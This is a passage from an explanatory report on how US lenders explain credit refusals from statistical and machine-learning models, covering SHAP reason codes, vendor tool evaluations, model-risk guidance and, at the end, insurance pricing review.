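| Delinquencies | 30 | 40 | 10 | 46 | 16 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 35 | 20 | 28 | 13 |
| Inquiries | 25 | 30 | 5 | 22 | −3 |
| Total | 90 | 150 | 60 | 124 | 34 |

She falls furthest short on utilization when compared with all applicants, but on delinquencies when compared with those who only just passed. Her inquiries are better than the average for that second group, so they are not a reason for refusal under that method. A bank that gives a single reason could lawfully cite either her card balances or her late payments, depending on which method it uses.

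Both would also be accurate, since each correctly reports the result of a comparison, but the applicant doesn't know which comparison the bank made. With only four factors, a notice listing every shortfall would look much the same under either method. The choice of method matters more when the lender gives only one or two reasons, or has dozens of factors to pick from.

It also affects what she is likely to do next. She can pay down a card within months, but a late payment usually stays on a US credit report for seven years. Neither change alone would be enough. Raising her utilization points to the average for all applicants would bring her total to 115, and raising her delinquency points to the average for those who just passed would bring it to 106.

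The commentary leaves other details to the lender. It doesn't define "slightly above", and it lets the lender calculate the averages either while developing the scorecard or while using it. If a different mix of applicants lowered the overall average for utilization from 45 to 33, length of history would become her first reason, although nothing about her or the scorecard had changed. A lender may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either of the two methods. This is a fairly loose standard, since the two can disagree.

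### From points to Shapley values

The nonprofit research group FinRegLab reported in its overview *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) that lenders were by then using machine-learning models to decide credit applications from hundreds of thousands of people and small businesses every week. Many of these models do not add up separate points for each factor. The effect of high utilization may depend on whether the applicant has also paid late, so the lender has no separate points for utilization to compare with an average.

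SHAP, the attribution method introduced earlier, gets around this with a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who contributed to it. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's average prediction when the inputs in a set *S* take the applicant's values and all other inputs take the values of people in a reference group, known as the baseline. If the model has *n* inputs, the share that belongs to input *i* is

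*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when the applicant's value for *i* replaces the baseline's. The first bracket is a weight, which makes the whole sum an average of that change over every order in which one could introduce the inputs. The shares of all the inputs add up to the gap between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction for the baseline.

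Take a model with two inputs. It predicts a 4% chance of default for people with neither high utilization nor late payments, 10% for those with high utilization alone, 12% for those with late payments alone, and 30% for those with both. The applicant has both, and the lender compares her with somebody who has neither:

- If utilization comes first, it adds 6 percentage points (from 4% to 10%), and late payments then add 20.
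- If late payments come first, they add 8 points (from 4% to 12%), and utilization then adds 18.

The averages are 12 points for utilization and 14 for late payments, which add up to the 26-point gap. Late payments have the larger average, so they are the first reason for refusal.

Now suppose that half the people in the reference group have also paid late. Compared with one of them, the applicant's late payments account for no points and her utilization accounts for 18. Averaged over both halves of the group, utilization accounts for 15 points and late payments for 7, so utilization becomes the first reason. For an ordinary scorecard, the formula gives the same shortfalls as the table above, with whichever group of applicants the lender uses as the baseline. A lender that moves from a scorecard to SHAP therefore still has to choose a comparison group.

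Lenders choose the comparison in several ways. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, describe comparing each refused applicant with an accepted one, who may be the same person for every refusal or may be chosen to suit the applicant. Lenders can also compare the applicant with a whole group of approved borrowers. SHAP also explains only the model's score. If the bank automatically refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy, the commentary requires it to give the bankruptcy as a reason, whatever the score.

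When inputs are correlated, mixing the applicant's values with other people's can create impossible applicants, such as someone who has no credit cards but has used 95% of her card limits. The training data contains no such person, so the model's prediction for her may mean little. The lender can instead fill in the missing inputs with values that usually accompany the known ones. But then an input can receive blame even if it has no effect on the model's prediction. If the model uses only utilization, and card balances are perfectly correlated with it, the formula gives half the blame to each. A notice could then name card balances, although the commentary limits the reasons to factors the lender actually scored.

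Finally, the lender has to turn inputs into phrases. Blattner and colleagues point out that a machine-learning model may have separate inputs for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, where an older model had one input for late payment. Suppose SHAP gives these three inputs 5, 4 and 4 points and gives utilization 7. If the lender lists them separately, utilization comes first. If it adds the three together, late payments come first with 13. If it also adds utilization to card balances (5 points) and new loans (3 points) under a heading such as "level of debt", debt comes first with 15. Each grouping is reasonable, and none changes the model's prediction.

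A lender can take the final wording from the sample forms in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* or write its own reason codes. Blattner and colleagues note that stock phrases reduce legal uncertainty and reveal less about a lender's methods to its competitors. They may also be easier for applicants to understand than the names of individual inputs. But the lender still has to reduce a model with hundreds of inputs to about four phrases, so the letter omits more of what the model did than a letter based on a scorecard would.

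### Testing the vendors' tools

SHAP always produces an answer, whether or not it has found the inputs that mattered. In 2022 the CFPB told lenders to validate the methods behind their notices but did not specify how, and it has since withdrawn that guidance. FinRegLab and two Stanford professors, Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, designed tests and ran them on commercial products. They released the work in 2022 and updated it in July 2023.

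The researchers used credit bureau records for more than 600,000 people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. Their models predicted whether each person would become seriously delinquent on any card, have a card debt written off or go bankrupt within two years. Two relatively simple models, a logistic regression (which adds up weighted inputs much as a scorecard does) and a small neural network, each had 44 inputs. A larger neural network and an XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees, each had 652. Given one applicant who defaulted and one who did not, the XGBoost model rated the defaulter as riskier 87% of the time, against 82% for the logistic regression.

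The researchers counted anyone with a predicted chance of default above 10% as refused, and used the XGBoost model to sample 3,000 refusals. Seven vendors took part in the wider project: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Five of them submitted sets of the four inputs, or drivers, that they considered most responsible for each refusal. The researchers produced four more sets with free, open-source software. Most of the nine sets came from SHAP. The others came from LIME, which slightly varies an applicant's inputs, records the model's predictions, and fits a simple linear model to them.

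Nobody knows the true reasons for a complex model's decision, so both tests of fidelity were indirect. In the neighbor test, the researchers looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four drivers. If the model would have accepted that applicant, something else must have mattered. In the perturbation test, they moved each driver in a favorable direction and measured how much the predicted chance of default fell. They also ran both tests on four inputs picked at random.

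| How the tool chose the drivers | Complex models: lookalikes accepted | Complex models: change in predicted default | Logistic regression: lookalikes accepted | Logistic regression: change in predicted default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| Random choice | 33% | 0 | 27% | +1 point |

For the complex models, LIME did only slightly better than chance on the neighbor test, and improving the drivers it identified raised the predicted risk on average. The best SHAP tools did much better on both tests. Improving the drivers they identified also lowered predicted risk more than improving the inputs most closely correlated with those drivers, so the tools were identifying more than just a group of related inputs.

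The way tools ranked inputs within SHAP also made a large difference. Some ranked them by absolute value, ignoring whether each input had raised or lowered the predicted risk. The worst of these let through 24% of lookalikes, compared with 6% for the worst tool that counted only inputs that raised the risk. Ranking by absolute value can put a factor that helped the applicant on the list of reasons for refusing her. For example, a long credit history that counted in her favor could appear in the letter as "length of credit history". She would be unlikely to spot the error, because the lender need not state whether each factor helped or hurt her.

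Blattner and colleagues found that open-source tools did not perform significantly better or worse than the vendors' products. A lender with capable staff could therefore have got similar fidelity without paying a vendor, so any payment would have to be for something else, such as support, speed or someone to share the blame. The choice of method mattered more than the details of how each company applied it.

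The results give buyers limited help in choosing between vendors because the researchers masked the companies' names. Zest AI, for example, says its Shapley-based method accounts for how inputs act together, which methods that change one input at a time can miss. The evaluation gives some support to SHAP when a tool uses it carefully, but outsiders cannot tell from the published results how Zest's version performed.

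The two tests also sometimes disagree. On the logistic regression, SHAP did better on the neighbor test and LIME did better on the perturbation test, probably because LIME's linear approximation suits a nearly linear model. Three years later, Shanklin and colleagues proved that fidelity tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, a kind of conflict already present in the FinRegLab results. The vendors have also had three years to change their software. The evaluation is better evidence about methods and how to test them than about which products are good in 2026.

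The evaluation used models less polished than those a bank would use, and the data provider required the researchers to hide the meaning of some inputs from the vendors. Partly for that reason, no vendor converted its drivers into reason codes. The evaluation therefore covers the selection of inputs but not the grouping and wording, which can also change the reason the applicant receives.

### How often the tools agree

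Different tools often found different reasons for the same refusal. For the complex models, pairs among the nine sets of four drivers shared an average of 0.74 drivers. Two of the better SHAP tools shared 1.79, and two LIME tools shared 0.31. The average for all pairs was higher for the logistic regression, at 1.76.

Some of the disagreement is only about detail. One tool may name the change in an applicant's total monthly balances while another names the change in her store card balances. When the researchers sorted the inputs into 14 broader types, such as credit limit or mild delinquency, two of the better SHAP tools agreed on 2.25 drivers out of four for the complex models. With four categories of loan product, they agreed on 3.10. A lender can therefore make its reasons look more stable by making them vaguer, but a notice that gave "credit card" as the reason would be nearly useless.

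The same tool also gave different reasons for different models. The drivers that the better SHAP tools identified for the XGBoost model and the larger neural network overlapped by only 30%, although both models had learned from the same data and predicted almost equally well. The tools may not be at fault, since the models may have relied on different inputs. If so, an applicant refused by two banks could receive letters giving different reasons, each accurate for the model that bank used.

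### Reasons are not remedies

Blattner and colleagues gave the vendors a second task, which goes beyond what the law requires. For each of the 3,000 refused applicants, the vendors had to find a realistic set of changes, ideally no more than four, that would lead to approval within 12 months. The researchers told the vendors which inputs could change in a year, in which direction, and how much people's records had typically changed over the same length of time.

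The vendors used different methods. One tool took the four changeable inputs with the largest SHAP values and improved them all in small steps until the model approved the applicant or the changes became implausible. Another grouped approved applicants into clusters and looked for the cluster that the refused applicant could most easily join. Two used search algorithms designed for this task.

The suggested changes turned an average of 80% of refusals into approvals for the logistic regression, 36% for the XGBoost model and 27% for the larger neural network. Some of these successes were unrealistic. The tool with the best result for XGBoost got 98% of applicants approved, but it needed an average of 235 changes for each of them. The best result for the larger neural network was 73%, with 538 changes. A tool that kept to four changes got only 7% of applicants approved by the XGBoost model.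 Even for the logistic regression, where one tool got everyone approved with four changes, about half of that tool's suggestions were bigger changes than anybody in the data had made in a year.

The task is probably easier than these figures suggest for someone who narrowly missed approval, since the sample included people with very high predicted risk. The researchers also treated inputs as if they could change separately. When an applicant pays off a card, her balance, her utilization and several averages all improve together, which would help her more than the test assumed. But the benefit could be much smaller if she pays off the card with a personal loan.

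The reasons for a refusal were also a poor guide to reversing it. For the XGBoost model, the median applicant's four drivers shared only one input with the changes the same vendor suggested, and for 37% of applicants they shared none. The overlap might have been higher if the researchers had counted closely related inputs as the same. But a refused applicant who tries to fix the reasons in her letter may often be working on the wrong things, even when the letter is lawful and the tool has correctly identified the model's main drivers.

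## What the credit rules led lenders to buy

A lender that has to explain its refusals can either run a complex model and buy a tool that extracts reasons from it, or use a model simple enough not to need such a tool. For decades nearly all US lenders used simple models. Much of what they gave up for explanations is therefore hard to trace, because it was the benefit of complex models they didn't use.

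### Scorecards and restricted models

The history of card fraud detection suggests that the duty to give reasons influenced this choice. In 1992 HNC Software launched Falcon, a neural network that detects suspicious card payments, and many large card issuers adopted it. These issuers kept using scorecards to decide who could have a card. Under Regulation B, declining a single payment in a shop does not usually count as adverse action, so the issuer owes the customer no reasons, whereas refusing an application requires a notice. The two tasks also differed in other ways, as fraud changes faster than borrowing habits and scorecards already predicted default quite well. Still, the issuers could run neural networks and mostly did not use them for decisions they had to explain.

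Issuers could also get explanations of fraud scores, although no law required them. HNC's patent describes attaching reason codes to the scores, presumably because an investigator with a long list of alerts needs to know where to look. If so, the issuer pays for explanations that its own staff use.

Machine learning entered credit scoring gradually and with restrictions. VantageScore, which is owned by the three national credit bureaus, used it in 2017 to design scorecards for people with little recent credit history, but the product was still a scorecard. In 2018 Equifax, one of the bureaus, launched NeuroDecision, a neural network with a monotonicity constraint, which fixes the direction in which each input can move the score. If *x* is an applicant's number of late payments and *f* is her predicted risk, the constraint requires *f*(*x* + 1) ≥ *f*(*x*), whatever her other inputs are. This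 keeps every reason a lender gives for its decision in line with what the applicant would expect. Without the constraint, a model might learn that people with no card debt default slightly more often than people with a little, and a lender might have to tell an applicant that she owed too little.

Some banks developed readable models themselves. Agus Sudjianto, then head of model risk at Wells Fargo, and Aijun Zhang argued for such models in *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (2021), and their team later released free software for building and testing them. The team worked in the department that checks the bank's models, so it had its own reasons to want models it could read.

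Other lenders use complex credit-scoring models, some with more than a thousand inputs, according to a January 2025 special edition of the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights*. These lenders must still give reasons when they refuse credit. SHAP, introduced in 2017, can produce four reasons from almost any model, so the duty to give reasons now rules out far fewer models than it did when Falcon was new.

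### The cost in accuracy

Estimates of what lenders lose by using simple models vary widely. In 2018 FICO, the dominant US credit-score company, ran a competition to explain black-box models of default on home equity loans. Cynthia Rudin and Joanna Radin, in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019), report that Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model that predicted about as well as the black boxes. The dataset was small, with 23 inputs and about 10,000 applicants, so it may have contained few patterns that only a more complex model could capture.

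Andrés Alonso and José Manuel Carbó found a larger difference in data from a big Spanish bank. In *Understanding the Performance of Machine Learning Models to Predict Credit Default* (2021), they estimated that replacing logistic regression with XGBoost could reduce the regulatory capital a bank must hold against losses by 12.4% to 17%. That would be worth a lot to a bank, but only if its supervisor accepted the XGBoost model.

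Two American comparisons also favor complex models, but in both the complex model had more data. In the FinRegLab evaluation, the more accurate XGBoost model had 652 inputs and the logistic regression had only 44. In 2019 the CFPB published figures supplied by the online lender Upstart. Its model, which also considered education and employment, approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model and produced average interest rates 16% lower.

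None of these studies isolates how much model performance a lender loses by having to give reasons. To measure that loss, a lender would have to compare its best unrestricted model with its best model that yields acceptable reasons, using the same inputs and borrowers. Many lenders could do this, but they have little incentive to publish the result.

The cost could be large even if the difference in accuracy is small. For a lender with $1 billion in car loans, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the annual loss rate costs $1 million a year. The invented bank described earlier paid $300,000 a year for full understanding of its model, so a slight loss of accuracy could easily cost it more than all its explanation software and staff.

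### What lenders pay vendors

The most widely used explanations in US lending are not priced separately. A lender that buys a FICO score also receives reason codes, and would find the score hard to use lawfully without them. FICO charged a royalty of $4.95 per score for mortgage applications in 2025, and its scores business took in about $1.17 billion in the year to September 2025. FICO does not state in its accounts how much of this revenue comes from the codes. The codes cost very little to produce because a scorecard generates them as a by-product.

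Newer vendors also bundle explanations with other products. Zest AI supplies machine-learning models that come with reasons for refusals and fair-lending tests, mainly to credit unions, lenders owned by their customers. Its contracts are private, and the $200 million investment it announced in December 2024 reflects what investors expect from the whole business. Blattner and colleagues found that free software chose reasons about as well as the vendors' products, so lenders are probably paying mostly for the model itself, support and legal reassurance.

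Fair-lending software depends more directly on regulation. Some of it searches for alternative models that predict almost as well but refuse fewer people from a disadvantaged group. The CFPB removed one of the main reasons to buy such software in April 2026, when it dropped the discriminatory-effects test from Regulation B, although state law still gives lenders some incentive. A fall in sales since then would be good evidence of what the old rule was worth to vendors, but there are no public figures for these sales or for what lenders spend on explanations.

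Surveys cover lenders' concerns and methods, not their spending. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software, surveyed 148 financial institutions in early 2026, according to TechBullion. Explainability and transparency were the most acute AI regulatory concern for 28.4% (about 42 institutions), ahead of bias, privacy and fair lending. TechBullion interprets the ranking as a list of what supervisors are asking banks to prove, but it might equally reflect what vendors have been telling banks to worry about.

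British firms use many of the same tools, though US credit law doesn't apply to them. In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, about four fifths of the firms using AI had a method to explain it, and SHAP was among the most common. Data protection law may be part of the reason, but firms also need to know whether their models work.

### Model validation as a second source of demand

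US banks have had a separate reason to pay for explanations since April 2011, when the Federal Reserve (the Fed) and the OCC issued guidance on model risk. The guidance, which bankers know by its Fed reference number, SR 11-7, covers losses and bad decisions that result when a model is wrong or a bank misuses it. Its central idea is "effective challenge", meaning criticism of a model by people who understand it, did not build it and have enough authority to get it changed.

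Under SR 11-7, the validators of the car-loan model would have three main tasks:

- To check its conceptual soundness, they read the developers' evidence and ask whether the inputs and assumptions make sense, for example by changing one input and watching the score.
- For ongoing monitoring, they check that the bank still runs the model as intended on the kind of borrower it was built for, and compare it with other models.
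- For outcomes analysis, they compare predictions with results. If 4% of a group should have defaulted and 7% did, somebody has to find out why.

Banks were to review each model at least once a year and to validate vendors' models as well as their own. If a vendor kept its code secret, the bank had to rely more on testing how the model responded to different inputs. A vendor that wanted to sell to banks therefore had good reason to provide evidence of how its model worked.

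The Fed later applied these ideas to machine learning. *Fed's Brainard wary of black box AI models in consumer credit* reports that Lael Brainard, then a Fed governor, called the existing guidance "a good place to start" and singled out consumer lending as an area where understanding the model was critical. Validation departments also had more models to check. *The Evolution of Model Risk Management* (2017), by Ignacio Crespo and colleagues at the consulting firm McKinsey, estimated that the number of models at large institutions was growing by 10% to 25% a year. There is no public total for what banks spend on validation, or for how much of that goes to understanding opaque models.

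Validation probably improved understanding of the model more than the refusal letters did, because it required the bank's own staff to predict the model's behavior and find its errors. But validators could approve a model without looking at the letters it generated. The CFPB's January 2025 report shows this gap. Its examiners found lenders that had not done enough to check their notices, and directed them to test and validate how they chose the reasons.

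In April 2026 the Fed, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance. The OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13 and the Fed as SR 26-2, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

| | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All Fed and OCC banks, in proportion to their use of models; from 2017 also FDIC banks, mainly those above $1 billion in assets | Most relevant to banks above $30 billion in assets, and to smaller ones with unusual exposure to model risk |
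| Models | Quantitative methods based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory | Complex quantitative methods; simple arithmetic, fixed rules, generative AI and AI agents are outside it |
| Validation | Conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring, outcomes analysis | The same basic tasks, tailored to the bank's risks |
| Status | Guidance, although examiners did criticize banks for weak practices | No enforceable standards, and no supervisory criticism for non-compliance |

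Only several dozen of the roughly 4,300 insured US banks have more than $30 billion in assets, but they hold most of the money. The OCC had already told smaller banks in 2025 that they didn't have to validate every model every year. In April it also withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

The car loan scorecard probably still counts as a model under the new definition because its points are based on statistical theory, although adding them up is simple arithmetic. But a fixed rule that refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy appears to fall outside the guidance, even though the lender must name the bankruptcy in its letter.

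Banks may continue much as before, because they have already hired the validators and a bad model can still lose them money. Two months after the new guidance, *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) reported that the OCC and the Fed were asking banks hard questions about AI.

The OCC followed in November with a framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), titled after the Trump administration's name for all AI. The OCC tells examiners to focus more on the consequences of a mistake than on how sophisticated the model is. The framework is not legally binding either, but Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance.

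According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework includes explainability among several factors a bank could consider when it classifies the risk of an AI system, along with how reversible the system's decisions are and how much it acts on its own. The law firm's summary largely describes things a bank "may" do, which gives some support to Better Markets' objection, reported by NJTODAY.NEWS, that the framework neglects the responsibility of boards and senior managers for AI risk. The framework discusses what boards may do but does not require them to do it.

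MNI's *Fed's Oversight Cuts Present Risks To America-Barr* reports that the Fed planned to cut the staff of its supervision and regulation division by 30% by the end of 2026, and had told examiners to scrutinize lenders much less closely. Both changes make it less likely that examiners will have a 55% chance of catching an empty document, the level at which the hypothetical bank would buy full understanding instead.

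### Withdrawing the guidance but keeping the statute

The CFPB's two circulars on AI and refusal notices offer a partial test of how much guidance matters. In Circular 2022-03, the bureau told lenders that they had to give specific and accurate reasons however complex their model was, even if they did not fully understand it. Circular 2023-03, which the CFPB (2023) announced in September 2023, was the warning about sample forms described earlier. The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

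The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the notice requirement in Regulation B and the official commentary all stayed in force. The commentary already barred lenders from just ticking the closest reason on a sample form if it was not the factor they actually used. The circulars had mostly applied existing law to AI, so their withdrawal was a better sign of how closely the bureau would check compliance than of what the law required.

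If lenders bought explanations mainly because of the circulars, spending should have fallen and the reasons in letters should have become vaguer after the circulars were withdrawn in May 2025. There are no public figures on either. The Wolters Kluwer survey suggests that concern about explainability outlasted the circulars by most of a year, but this doesn't show that spending continued. The Massachusetts settlement with Earnest, two months after the withdrawal, also showed lenders that states could still penalize them.

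Even with good data, the test would be hard to interpret. The CFPB was cutting back its examinations of lenders at the same time, so a decline in the quality of notices might have little to do with the circulars. If the quality didn't change, lenders may have been obeying the statute all along, or may never have paid much attention to the circulars.

Mortgage data could help a little, because many lenders must give the government coded reasons for refusing loans. A rise in the share marked "other" would suggest that lenders were taking less care, but the codes are too broad to show whether a reason was accurate.

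The statute also allows refused applicants to sue, but this probably does not replace supervision. A court can award an individual up to $10,000 in punitive damages. For a class action, the limit is $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. If the invented bank's only penalty were one $500,000 class-action award every five years, and fully understanding its model would prevent it, the bank would save $100,000 a year in penalties and gain another $100,000 a year from better decisions, at a yearly cost of $300,000. Avoiding compensation for actual losses and lawyers' fees would save more, but the savings from lawsuits would have to double before the bank broke even. Most applicants would also struggle to discover that the reason in a letter was false.

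### What refused applicants got

Lenders have sent these letters for half a century, but there is surprisingly little evidence on what applicants do with them. No published study seems to follow a large group of refused applicants from the letter to their next application and record who read it, who understood it and who eventually got credit. The available evidence concerns credit reports and scores, which the letters sometimes lead people to check.

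Credit reports do contain errors that applicants could find. In a study that the Federal Trade Commission reported in December 2012, 1,001 people reviewed their credit reports with a trained helper. About a fifth of them disputed something and got a report changed, and about 5% had their score rise enough to put them in a better risk category for a car loan. An applicant reading a letter at home has no helper, so she may miss errors that these participants found.

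She may also never request the report. The CFPB estimated in 2012 that fewer than one in five people obtained a copy of their credit report in a given year. If 5% of refused applicants had an error that mattered and a fifth of those applicants checked their reports, about one in a hundred refused applicants would benefit. The share could well be higher, because refused applicants are more likely than other people to have an error and have more reason to look for it. But these figures make a large share unlikely.

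Information about credit scores can change behavior slightly. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (2021), Tatiana Homonoff, Rourke O'Brien and Abigail Sussman ran an experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers. Some received regular emails saying they could view their score. These borrowers were a little less likely to fall behind on payments, and their scores rose by less than one point on average. That is a worthwhile effect for an email, but such a small gain would rarely turn a refusal into an approval. The borrowers also already had loans, and the emails did not explain why any lender had refused them.

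Refusal letters might do better because the reader wants something specific, or worse because, as the FinRegLab tests suggest, the reasons can mislead her. Regulation B permits more than one comparison group for choosing reasons, so a lender could legally test which effect is stronger by assigning a group to each applicant at random and tracking whose later applications succeed.

Some lenders have gone further than the law requires. In 2020 Apple and Goldman Sachs introduced Path to Apple Card, a program that gave some refused applicants personalized steps to follow for up to four months and monthly progress updates. The lender had a commercial reason to do this, because applicants who improved their finances could become profitable customers. The companies have not published how many did.

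### What the duty may have kept out

Much of the benefit of requiring lenders to give reasons may come from deterring them from using certain models and factors. Applicants gain from this whether or not they read their letters, but they would not appear in any of the studies above. The Senate committee behind the 1976 amendments expected the requirement to work partly in this way.

In 2008 American Express cut the credit limit of a customer in Atlanta, and its letter to him gave as one reason that other people who shopped where he had shopped had a poor record of repayment. He could not have worked out from his own records that his choice of shops had counted against him. The letter attracted national press coverage, and Congress used the Credit CARD Act of 2009 to order a study of the practice. Any lender considering a similar factor now had to consider that its own letters might end up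 in the press.

Having reasons on file can also protect a lender. In 2019 Apple Card customers complained that husbands were getting much higher credit limits than their wives. New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, could identify the factors behind the disputed decisions. The department still criticized the bank's customer service and transparency, so the explanations had helped investigators more than the customers who first asked for them.

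These cases and the contrast between fraud detection and credit scoring make it plausible that the duty kept some unexplainable models and embarrassing factors out of lending, at fairly low cost. This is hard to prove because nobody records the models that lenders decide not to build. The argument is also stronger before 2017 than it is today, because a lender can now apply SHAP to a model with a thousand inputs and print four ordinary-sounding reasons.

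Keeping complex models out also hurt some applicants. If Upstart's figures are even roughly right, traditional models refused some people who would have repaid their loans. The letters these people received gave accurate reasons for the refusal, but a better model would have approved them.

### The Fed's warning and Colorado's new law

In November 2026 Michael Barr, a Fed governor, returned to the subject in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026), his fourth speech in a year to be entirely about AI. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) quotes him saying that developers struggle to make models "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable". He also wanted to reduce the risk that AI reinforces bias in consumer lending. Most of the speech was about other dangers, such as market manipulation,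 cyberattacks and faster bank runs, and it created no new duty for lenders.

PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports the concern that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. An applicant's right to check these records depends on where the lender got them. If her rent history came from a credit reporting company, she can get a copy and dispute it. If it came directly from a landlord, federal law gives her only the right to ask what kind of information the lender relied on.

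Colorado will soon give applicants much more. In May 2024 the state passed a general AI law, originally due to take effect in February 2026. It required firms that use AI for important decisions to manage its risks, assess its impact and notify the people affected, but exempted banks from a number of provisions. Crosman reports that the amended version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require banks to disclose clearly that they use AI in decisions affecting customers. Banks that refuse someone a loan or a new account will also have to show all the data behind the refusal and offer a way to correct it.

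A full list of the data used to assess an applicant is more likely to show her an error than a list of reasons for her refusal. Suppose a model has 652 inputs, as FinRegLab's XGBoost model did, and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. An applicant who sees only the four inputs behind her refusal has about a 4% chance of being shown an error. If she sees all 652, the chance is over 99%, with six or seven errors on average. The actual difference would be smaller because real errors tend to come in groups. For example, one false late payment can affect dozens of inputs.

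She would still have to recognize the errors, and many inputs, such as a ratio of average balances over two different periods, would mean little to her. She also couldn't tell from the list which errors mattered. She would do best with both documents, using the federal notice to decide which part of the Colorado list to check first.

Banks will need systems that can retrieve the exact data a model used, describe it in words a customer can understand, and rerun the decision after a correction. Many will presumably buy these from the vendors that already supply their models. If banks also count the corrections, their records in Colorado could provide the first direct evidence of how often refused applicants find a mistake and how often fixing it gets them the loan.

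## How insurers and their regulators check pricing models

In most US states, an insurer must file its car and home insurance prices with a state regulator, who can object to them. Borrowers who are refused a loan have no comparable power over the lender's model.

Each state regulates its own insurance market. State law usually requires that prices not be excessive, inadequate (too low to pay the claims) or unfairly discriminatory. Avoiding unfair discrimination roughly means that customers who cost the same to insure should pay the same. To show that its prices comply, an insurer submits a rate filing, which contains the price tables, the rules for applying them, an actuary's memorandum and supporting statistics. An actuary or analyst at the state insurance department reads the filing and sends the insurer questions and complaints, called objections. The insurer answers them, often over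 several rounds, and may change its prices or withdraw the filing.

The reviewer's power varies by state. Under prior approval, the insurer cannot charge the new prices until the department accepts them. Under file and use, the insurer can charge them once it has filed, and the department can disapprove them later. State regulators work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose staff help states review pricing models. In a draft manual for those staff, the NAIC (2025) notes that some states must respond to a filing within a fixed time, often 30 days. In many states, a filing takes effect if the department misses its deadline.

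### Taking a price apart

Suppose an insurer starts with a base price of $600 a year for car insurance. It multiplies this by 1.25 for a young driver, 0.90 for low mileage and 1.10 for the territory where she lives:

$600 × 1.25 × 0.90 × 1.10 = $742.50

Anyone with a calculator can see what each factor does. Without the young-driver factor she would pay $594, so her age costs her $148.50. A reviewer can also check each number separately:

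- For the base price, the reviewer compares the premiums the insurer expects to collect with the claims and expenses it expects to pay. A base price 5% too high makes every customer's price 5% too high.
- For the young-driver factor, she compares young drivers' claims with older drivers' claims. She also checks that the insurer has not charged twice for the same risk, which could happen if many young drivers live in expensive territories.
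- For low mileage, she asks how the insurer knows the mileage, and whether another factor, such as a score from a tracking device, already rewards people for driving less.
- For territory, she asks whether there are enough claims to support the number.

Actuaries normally give a territory's own experience less weight when it has few claims. A common rule gives it full weight once the territory has 1,082 claims. Below that, the weight is the square root of the ratio of the territory's claims to 1,082. If a territory has 270 claims and they suggest a factor of 1.20, the weight is about one half, and the insurer averages 1.20 with the statewide factor of 1.00 to get 1.10. A reviewer who finds only 27 claims behind the 1.10 has good grounds to object, because the weight should have been about 0.16 and the factor about 1.03.

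Insurers usually estimate the factors with a generalized linear model (GLM), which fits them all at once so that overlapping risks do not count twice. For pricing, the model usually adds up each factor's effect on the logarithm of the expected cost. For this driver, the effects are 0.223 for age, −0.105 for mileage and 0.095 for territory. They add up to 0.213, and raising *e* to that power gives 1.2375, the same as multiplying the three factors. Insurers can therefore turn the model into a price table that gives the same prices.

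Real tables are harder to read than this one. Rough Notes' *Actuaries at Play* quotes the NAIC's admission that the relationship between a GLM's output and cost is "not always easy to understand". A plan may have dozens of factors, and one of them may come from another model, such as an insurance score based on the customer's credit report. A reviewer can easily multiply by a factor of 1.15 for a poor score, but learns little from it about how the score works.

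### Replacing the table with trees

A gradient boosting machine, such as the XGBoost model in the credit tests, builds hundreds of small decision trees in sequence, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. It can find combinations of risks that nobody thought to look for. Suppose it produces these prices in the young driver's territory:

| | Average mileage | Low mileage |
|---|---|---|
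| Older driver | $660 | $594 |
| Young driver | $858 | $742.50 |

Our driver still pays $742.50, but the model no longer has a single young-driver factor to check. Youth adds 25% to the price at low mileage and 30% at average mileage. A partial dependence plot, a common tool for explaining such models, shows the average prediction for each age across all customers. If half of them have low mileage and the other half average mileage, the averages are $627 for older drivers and $800.25 for young ones. The plot would show a surcharge of about 28%, which nobody pays.

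Young people who drive a lot may well be especially risky, as the tree model predicts. An actuary who knew about this pattern could add it to the table as an extra factor of 1.04 for young drivers with average mileage, which gives exactly the same four prices. The difficulty is scale, because a model with 500 trees, each making up to four splits in a row, can contain 8,000 separate values, and each customer's price depends on 500 of them.

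### What the NAIC tells reviewers to ask

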